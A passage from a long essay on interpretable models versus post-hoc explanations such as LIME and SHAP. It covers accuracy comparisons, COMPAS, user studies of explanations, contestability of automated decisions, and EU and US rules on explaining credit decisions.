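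An explanation of one decision also doesn't have to hold for every applicant. With a very narrow kernel, LIME correctly reports how far our applicant's score would fall if they lost either advantage. The same surrogate is badly wrong about someone with neither advantage, but that is a problem only if somebody uses it for such a person. The user needs to know how far the explanation extends, and the theorems on informativeness show that this usually requires a guarantee about the classifier. Rudin's premise is therefore too strong. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people who receive an explanation often can't tell where it stops being right.

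### Debugging a model and justifying a decision

A wrong explanation does less harm when someone will check it. An engineer who suspects a fault can treat an explanation as a lead and test it, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tried the newsgroup classifier on new web pages. If the lead is false, the engineer loses only the time spent testing it.

Rudin is sceptical even about this use, because an engineer with a black box and an explanation model has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But one of her examples supports it. Researchers found that a network for reading chest x-rays was responding to the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explainable one, would have exposed the problem.

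When an explanation is used to justify a decision, nobody runs an experiment afterwards that would reveal a mistake in it. A defendant who is given a false reason for a high risk score usually can't query the model to refute it, and a judge who believes the reason may act on it.

Some of the harms that Rudin describes, however, would be reasons to prefer models that people can inspect even if every post-hoc explanation were perfect. COMPAS, for example, doesn't take account of how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to combine its score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a published scorecard, a judge could see that the current charge is missing and decide how much to adjust for it. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor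 activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out why, because the model was proprietary.

### Why noisy data favour simple models

Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the "Occam dilemma". He also observed that many different models can predict about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that this effect undermines the dilemma, because some of those models are probably simple.

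She attributes the large number of good models to noise, meaning that people with the same features have different outcomes. If two applicants with identical records take out identical loans, and one repays while the other loses her job and defaults, no model of those records can predict both outcomes correctly.

Noise in the recorded outcomes brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose a complex model misclassifies 10% of people and a simple one misclassifies 15%. If each person's recorded outcome is then flipped with a probability of 20%, the complex model is wrong about 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of people, and the simple one about 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. In general, if the chance of a flip is ρ, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If the Rashomon set includes every model within three points of the best, the simple model is now in the set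 because of the noise.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that also involves what analysts do:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. For the complex model above, the variance of the error on one person rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.
2. With more variance, a model's performance on the training data is a worse guide to its performance on new people. The main term in their bound on this difference grows with the square root of the variance, so here it would rise by about 46%, other things being equal.
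3. Analysts notice the difference when they test on held-back data, and they switch to simpler models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, a standard validation procedure chose shallower decision trees.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger share is nearly as good as the best. This share is called the Rashomon ratio. Semenova and colleagues found the pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

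An estimated 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy, so it is realistic to assume noisy labels. But a high Rashomon ratio doesn't by itself mean that a readable model is among the good ones, because the ratio can rise simply because the analyst is considering fewer models.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) assume that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, which lets them infer that some of the many good models are simple. Suppose that for every deep tree there is a shallow tree that classifies at least 98% of people the same way. Then some shallow tree has an error rate at most two points higher than that of the best deep tree. If 20% of outcomes are flipped at random, the gap is at most 1.2 points. And if the Rashomon set is large enough to contain several separate groups of similar deep trees, each group contains a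 different shallow tree, so the developer has several simple models to choose from.

Rudin and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, partly because trees can approximate almost any function, though the trees may need to be large. For example, if the outcome depends on whether a person has an odd or even number of ten equally common and independent features, a tree that checks fewer than ten of them does no better than guessing. Real data rarely follow such a pattern, but the theory doesn't rule it out for a particular dataset.

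Semenova and colleagues recommend running several standard methods before searching for a readable model. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is more likely to succeed. They also examined 52 public datasets, using trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, training error fell and then levelled off, after which the Rashomon ratio dropped, because extra complexity added many more bad models while hardly improving accuracy.

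### Accuracy in direct comparisons

In 2018 FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model that predicted defaults about as well as the black boxes, and the team won a special prize. This is a good counterexample to the belief that credit scoring needs a black box, but it comes from only one dataset.

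*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) makes a broader comparison, covering 40 yes/no prediction tasks. Of these, 24 use real data on subjects such as credit, health and marketing, and 16 use artificial data. Krishnamoorthy split each dataset into five parts, tested the models on each part in turn, and chose their settings using only the other four. Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LightGBM and XGBoost are widely used programs for boosted trees. EBM is the explainable boosting machine. RuleFit extracts if-then rules from trees and combines them in a linear model. IAIML is Krishnamoorthy's own method, tested in two versions.

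| Model | AUC, all 40 | AUC, 24 real | AUC, 16 artificial | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 0.9080 | 0.9350 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 0.9094 | 0.9295 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 0.9079 | 0.9301 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 0.9003 | 0.9289 | 131 |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 0.9002 | 0.9259 | 122 |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 0.8980 | 0.9151 | 120 |

The EBM came first overall only because of the artificial data, which include many tests of interactions between pairs of features, and an EBM can represent these interactions directly. On the real data, LightGBM led by 0.0014, which means that in 10,000 random pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, it would put about 14 more in the right order. Krishnamoorthy didn't test whether the difference between these two models could be due to chance, and averages can hide larger gaps on particular datasets. Still,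 a lender would have trouble justifying a black box with a difference this small.

The last column gives Krishnamoorthy's count of the pieces a reviewer would have to inspect, such as the cells in an EBM's lookup tables, the leaves of boosted trees, or RuleFit's rules. By this count, the EBM is about as large as LightGBM. The count exaggerates how hard an EBM is to read, because a person can take in a curve made of hundreds of cells at a glance. But models with 120 to 140 parts scored roughly 0.01 lower than LightGBM on the real data, so the loss in accuracy depends on how much a reader is willing to inspect.

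Koike (2026) goes further in *BAM*, arguing that an EBM's plots are often too irregular to interpret or to check against what experts know. BAM replaces the detailed table for each pair of features with a smooth, lopsided bell shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and approached the accuracy of additive models with unrestricted pair terms. If Koike is right, the transparent models that lose almost no accuracy in the table above are only partly transparent.

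Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables, though a black box could still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

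*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model on real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither kind was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, although this advantage has narrowed over the years. Many of the papers did not report the size of their networks, so it is hard to know how well the researchers had tuned them.

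A developer who wants a transparent model still doesn't know in advance which type to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared seven transparent classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Measurable properties of the data, such as its size or how well a straight line separates the classes, did little to predict which classifier would do best. The ranking was clearer for tasks where the output is a number instead of a class, with EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a short mathematical formula) at the top. One inaccurate decision tree is therefore not enough evidence that a problem needs a black box. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes the use of a complex model when a readable one would have done about as well as a common mistake. It recommends starting with simple models and measuring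 what each increase in complexity gains.

Transparent models now have to compete with TabPFN as well as boosted trees. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, so it can make predictions for a new table without further training. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. An EBM that matches LightGBM may therefore still be less accurate than the best available black box, especially when data are scarce. If Rudin is right that complex networks can't make much difference on noisy problems, TabPFN should gain little on loan defaults or rearrests, and more where the features almost determine the outcome. A lender can check by testing an EBM and TabPFN on its own records.

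### Three rules against COMPAS

The most famous comparison is between two models that predict rearrest. According to Rudin, the three-rule list that CORELS found is as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, and has similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The list is free, and a defendant can check it in seconds.

This is strong evidence that courts gain no accuracy by paying for a secret formula, but weaker evidence about complex models in general. COMPAS isn't a product of machine learning, and Rudin believes from its documentation that the formula would be readable if the company published it. She supports the wider claim with studies in which standard and transparent machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. The rules match COMPAS in accuracy, but both are wrong about many people, and not necessarily the same people. In Krishnamoorthy's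 comparison, the COMPAS records were among the hardest datasets, with AUCs below 0.80.

People also disagree about what COMPAS computes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused the tool of racial bias. Rudin replies that the linear model was a surrogate, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear.

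An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a risk score depends only on age, and is 10 at age 20 and 2 at ages 40 and 60. Half the people in group X are 20 and half are 60, while everyone in group Y is 40. The formula

score = 14 − 0.2 × age − 4 (if in group Y)

reproduces every score exactly. It seems to give members of group Y a four-point advantage, but group membership plays no part in the real score. The formula uses it to make up for the fact that a straight line can't follow the drop between 20 and 40. Rudin doesn't claim to have proved that this happened with COMPAS, only that it is entirely possible. Nor would it settle whether COMPAS is fair, since age and criminal history are themselves correlated with race.

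Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. Rudin writes that it requires more than 130 factors, and that typing errors are common and sometimes determine bail decisions. If each of 130 answers had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires would have at least one error. But the company behind COMPAS, now called equivant, said in 2018 that its risk assessment uses only six inputs, and that most of the other questions concern a defendant's needs. With six inputs, about 6% of questionnaires would have an error that could affect the risk assessment. Critics and defenders are arguing from partial reconstructions and the company's word, whereas anyone can count the inputs to the rule list.

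### Images and language

The case for transparent models is much weaker when the input is a photograph or text. Rudin originally cited prototype networks as a sign that transparent models could match black boxes there too. But these networks lost a few points of accuracy in some tests, and most of their layers are still unreadable. In 2025 Rudin acknowledged that extremely complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are almost always right.

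This explanation combines two separate questions, which are whether the features determine the outcome and whether each feature means something by itself. Predicting from a scan which patients will develop cancer within five years is a noisy problem, because much depends on events after the scan. Yet a scorecard can't use raw pixels, so a person or another model must first turn them into features such as the size of a lump. The noise is a reason to think that a simple model could make the prediction from those features, but not that a simple model could extract them from the pixels.

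### The cost of building a readable model

Rudin concedes that transparent models take more work. Developers have to decide what counts as readable in their field, define meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem, and many organisations have nobody trained to do this. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the weights, before an algorithm helped. She argues that when the stakes are high, this work is a smaller burden than the consequences of a flawed model.

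Computing time is now a minor drawback of transparent models, at least for datasets of ordinary size. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, choosing the settings took an average of 21 seconds for an EBM and 8 seconds for LightGBM, while RuleFit needed about two minutes. The time people spend is harder to reduce, because a readable model is useful only if someone who knows the subject reads it.

A transparent model can improve accuracy when experts read it and comment on it. Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using messy records that included dispatchers' typed notes and very old data on underground cables. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm.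 Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because everyone in them works with the same fixed data. They also don't cover the case of a company with clean data and no experts to consult, which gains little from the extra work.

### Trade secrets

A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could copy the model onto an index card. Rudin calls this a major obstacle and sees no way around it except through policy. The company profits from secrecy but isn't harmed by individual mistakes, such as a data-entry error that keeps a prisoner in custody for extra years. Companies also have a reason to make secret models more complicated than necessary, since outsiders could easily reconstruct a simple one.

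Defenders of secrecy reply that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model can't be gamed, because improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. This argument works for features that cause repayment, such as lower debt, but less well for features that only correlate with it. If a lender published that applicants with an old bank account get extra points, people could keep unused accounts open without becoming any more likely to repay.

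Rudin makes two proposals. The stronger would forbid companies to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate transparent model exists. Developers of transparent models could receive a lump sum instead of licence fees. She admits that if the rule applied too broadly, it might drive companies away from work that benefits society. The weaker proposal would only require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. This could work even when the black box is more accurate, since buyers and regulators could see the difference and decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability. A company could still train the transparent model carelessly to make its black box look better, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this.

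### Using a black box to build a transparent model

One way to combine a black box with a transparent model is distillation, in which developers train a simple model to reproduce the black box's scores and then use the simple model to make decisions. LIME also fits a simple model to a black box, but the black box is still used to make the decisions, so any mismatch between the two makes the explanation wrong. After distillation, a mismatch can affect accuracy, but the formula people read is the one used to make the decisions.

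Black boxes can also help people find better features for transparent models. In *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) use a flexible model to construct new features and then train a simpler model on them. If the black box showed that risk jumps at a certain income, a linear model could include "income above that level" as a yes/no feature. In tests on a range of public datasets, features from black boxes improved some linear models. The results also led them to question whether complex models generally outperform linear ones.

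Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on loans from LendingClub, ranked the 87 features by their SHAP values, and trained an EBM on the top ten. The EBM performed at least as well as XGBoost did with all the features, though the comparison somewhat favors the EBM because they hadn't tuned the original models extensively. With all 87 features, the models' AUCs were close: 0.674 for the EBM, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression.

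The EBM's plot for loan amount and income together also seemed to show, oddly, that people with small loans and high incomes were more likely to default. The plot shows only an adjustment to the separate curves for each feature, which both looked sensible, so these applicants don't necessarily get a high total risk. But a bank would struggle to explain the plot to a regulator. Schwartz and colleagues found that including nine such pairs of features improved their performance measures by 0.4% at most, so the bank could leave them out.

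Using SHAP to rank features is safer than using it to justify a decision. A bad ranking may make the final model less accurate, but the developer can detect this by testing the model. Applicants would never receive the SHAP values as reasons. In this case the lender might not have needed SHAP, since the EBM's own ranking was much the same.

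## What explanations do for the people who use them or are judged by them

Defenders of transparent models assume that people can understand a model they can read and will act sensibly on what they learn. Defenders of LIME and SHAP assume the same about explanations. Whether this is true depends on the user. A developer wants to find a classifier's faults before anyone relies on it. A loan officer or doctor has to decide whether to accept a particular prediction. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what to change, or whether the refusal was a mistake.

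### Developers looking for faults

Explanations should work best for developers, who know the data and can test whatever they find. In the 2016 LIME experiments, most students spotted the classifier that relied on snow. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, set a harder task for 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Six worked with an additive model and its curves, and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees that were about as accurate. The researchers had built six common problems into the task and asked a question about each:

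| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| Two columns both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were sorted into arbitrary bins | 3 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |

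Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any expression of doubt counted as noticing. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The altered ages made the predictions jump at age 38. One participant saw this jump in the additive model's curve and couldn't explain it, but decided that it made sense.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less likely to consider it ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated it as more ready than not. Participants who used the additive model read its plots more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and found the work less demanding. This supports the claim that additive models are easier to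 read, although the two software packages also drew their plots differently.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that experience changes how developers use these tools. Its 12 experts and 11 novices used SHAP to explore records of the Titanic's passengers. Novices tended to let the plots guide them, which risks over-reliance, while experts started from their own hypotheses and used SHAP selectively. The novices still answered more questions about the model and data correctly (81% compared with 74%), apparently because they had studied every plot, but with groups this small the gap could be due to chance. Reading a plot correctly is also a different skill from doubting what it shows, which Kaur and colleagues' participants often failed to do.

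### Trust and correct reliance

Someone who trusts a classifier is willing to accept its predictions. Correct reliance means accepting them when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 yes/no decisions and gets 80 right. A loan officer who accepts them all also gets 80 right. One who overrides ten at random can expect to reverse eight correct decisions and fix two mistakes, leaving 74 right. One who overrides ten of the mistakes gets 90 right. All three could feel equally confident, so asking users whether they trust a system doesn't show whether its explanations help.

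A fair test also needs people who see the prediction without the explanation. In one clinical experiment, Lundberg and others asked five anaesthetists to judge from past surgical records whether a patient's blood oxygen was at risk of falling too low. The doctors did better with a system that showed a prediction and its SHAP values than without it. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that nobody saw the prediction alone. The prediction could therefore account for all of the improvement.

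### A clear model and a missed mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, so the conditions differed only in how the model looked.

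In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions significantly more closely than people who used an eight-feature black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

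The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected these errors less than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layouts. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared. In an experiment where participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who couldn't.

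The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a doctor who uses the same scorecard every day might do better. Still, the result weakens the argument that people will catch a transparent model's mistakes because they can see how it works. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem by studying a model's curves before anyone used it to make decisions. Noticing one bad prediction while working through a series of cases is a different task, and it may depend more on the design of the screen than on the type of model.

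### Fraud analysts

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three fraud analysts who review an online retailer's transactions when a random forest is unsure whether a purchase is fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the forest's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features chosen by LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for explaining tree-based models.

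Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases from half to 15%, the actual rate among purchases that analysts review, and let the analysts pass cases to a senior colleague. Some of the explanations were placebos that listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

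The repeat also measured lost revenue. Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare, since approving every purchase would be 85% accurate. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the retailer's loss at $300 for missing a $100 fraud and $80 for refusing an honest $100 purchase.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
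| Data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

In 2021 the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was statistically significant. In 2022 the score improved both speed and accuracy. Explanations did not improve the quality of decisions any further, and real ones did no better than random ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower than the score alone did.

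The analysts still said they were sure of more of their decisions with LIME (36%) than with the score alone (24%), although revenue loss was highest with LIME (the difference in losses was not significant). They reported less confidence with the placebos, so they could tell a reasonable explanation from an absurd one, but this didn't improve their decisions. Both studies had only three participants and showed them the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences.

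*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a similar result. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from real financial transactions and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. No version improved their performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

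Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that standard computed measures, such as faithfulness and how few features share the credit, did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful. The choice between marginal and conditional values didn't help these participants make better decisions, though it may still matter to an auditor. All three fraud studies involved researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

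### What refused applicants learn

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. One group received no explanation. Another saw the points table of a simple scoring model. The other two groups received explanations of a neural network, either as Shapley values or as counterfactuals, which gave the loan amount and the duration at which the refusal would have become an approval. Participants rated statements about the algorithm from 1 to 7, then answered two questions on each topic:

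| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the application to get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew how to change it (0–2 correct) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knew what had counted for or against them (0–2 correct) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could predict the effect of other differences (0–2 correct) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

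People shown Shapley values were the best at saying what had counted for or against them. They also felt more able to get the loan than people given no explanation, but did hardly any better when tested. This fits the theory, since an attribution doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed.

The questions were harder than they look because these models favoured larger loans, so the right answer was to ask for 3,500 euros, which few people would guess. The counterfactuals covered the two features in the questions about changing the application, which gave people who saw them an advantage on those questions. On other features, they did worse than people with no explanation. The points table was the best guide overall, but it had only six features, and a longer one might have been harder to use.

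### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

Someone refused a loan could ask for a larger one to satisfy the algorithm. This would be recourse, in which a person takes the decision as given and changes something to get a different one. Someone who thinks the bank is wrong to prefer larger loans could instead contest the refusal, but would need evidence that it was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestation as an attempt to change a past one.

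The same explanation can be good for recourse and poor for contestation. For example, the lender that gives 0.9 to anyone with a steady income or low debt and 0.2 to everyone else refuses an applicant whose file shows neither. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have been approved with a steady income. That is accurate and useful advice. But if her debt is low and the lender recorded it wrongly, the explanation gives her no reason to check that entry, because it mentions only income. Huang and Grote argue more generally that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

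Freiesleben, Meding and König (*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, 2026) extend this criticism to LIME and anchors (rules that usually lead to the same decision). They hold the lender to its own goals, such as lending to people whose chance of repaying is above a certain level. An applicant can then challenge a refusal by showing that her true features put her above that level, and that an error in the lender's model or data led it to misjudge her chance.

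An explanation might help her do this if it conflicts with a sensible expectation. Freiesleben and colleagues examined three such conflicts and proved what follows if the expectation is correct and certain technical conditions hold:

| Explanation | Expectation that it conflicts with | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | The decision is wrong for some input nearby |
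| LIME | A higher income should not reduce the chance of repayment | The predicted probability is wrong for some input nearby |
| Anchor | A certain fact is enough to justify approval | The decision is wrong for some input nearby |

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant after 23 months in her job, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved her after 24. If the two cases deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at 24 months rather than her refusal. Similarly, a negative weight for income in a LIME explanation can show that the model is wrong about somebody with similar features while its prediction for her is right. Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so an error in another case is a weak reason to overturn a particular decision.

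The expectation may also be mistaken. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a conflict can be a starting point for a challenge. An applicant who finds one could reasonably ask for a review, but would need other evidence to succeed.

### Evidence that could overturn a decision

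Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders give applicants access to better evidence. The most direct evidence is a wrong entry in the applicant's file. She would need to see the data the lender used and rerun the classifier with the correct values. If correcting her debt changes the score from 0.2 to 0.9, the lender can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model.

Another kind is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models with different random seeds and other equally defensible settings, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she deserves approval, 70 models are wrong about her, and if she deserves refusal, 30 are, so at least 30% are wrong either way. This shows that the decision is uncertain but not which side is right, and most of the models still support the lender. It seems a better reason to have a person review her case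 than to approve her automatically.

Finally, an applicant or student might have evidence that the model didn't use. A student whom a program flags for cheating, for example, could produce early drafts and the document's version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of mistakes. In practice, the lender or school has no model that includes the new evidence, so a person has to judge how much it matters.

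All of this costs money, and letting applicants query a model could reveal trade secrets. Huang and Grote therefore suggest limiting the number of queries per person. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) similarly proposes letting people test changed inputs without seeing inside the model. This would let applicants choose the questions, whereas a list of reasons contains only what the lender's method selected.

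Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they obtained none. Stewart warns that strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to succeed. The coding makes this problem worse, because borderline cases counted as having partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is also a sign of a strong case. The figures therefore can't show how many more people would succeed if they had access.

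Two of the cases show how access can make a difference. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS even though the defendant couldn't verify his score. In a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law compared results across many applicants and showed that the hiring software rejected older people. Separate explanations for each applicant might never have revealed that pattern. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

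### How many explanations an auditor needs

A party with an interest in the outcome can influence post-hoc explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether outsiders could detect false ones. In their framework, an auditor or a group of users collects many decisions with their explanations and checks them for consistency. They proved upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this takes and found that the number can be enormous, especially with many features.

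The difficulty depends on how local the explanations are. If an explanation applies only to people who closely resemble one applicant, the auditor needs to find such people to contradict it. As a rough illustration, suppose that the features are independent and that an explanation covers a tenth of the population on each one. With two features it covers 1 person in 100, and with ten features only 1 in 10 billion. Two neighbours with contradictory explanations may never appear in the same sample.

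Auditing a published scorecard is easier because the same formula applies to everyone. Any applicant can enter her own data and compare the result with the lender's decision, and a single mismatch proves something is wrong. This check shows only whether the lender follows the formula, not whether the formula is fair or accurate.

### What the law requires

EU and US law set out what loan applicants must be able to learn, but neither requires lenders to use a transparent model or any particular explanation method, such as LIME or SHAP.

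In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

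The EU Court of Justice described the duty to explain automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

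A counterfactual explanation might therefore meet the legal standard, although John-Mathews's results suggest that people who read one could misjudge the rest of the model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also supports access to the evidence they propose, including what-if queries and signs of disagreement among models, but the Court has not adopted this interpretation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It was due to start on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so the right may have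 little practical effect before then.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets people dispute errors in their credit files, much like the correction of wrong data that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend.

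Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a decision based on a scoring system must relate to factors the system actually scored. A lender that relied on conditional SHAP values could break this rule, because they can attribute part of a decision to a feature the classifier ignores. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. Two lenders using the same classifier could therefore lawfully give different reasons to applicants with identical files.
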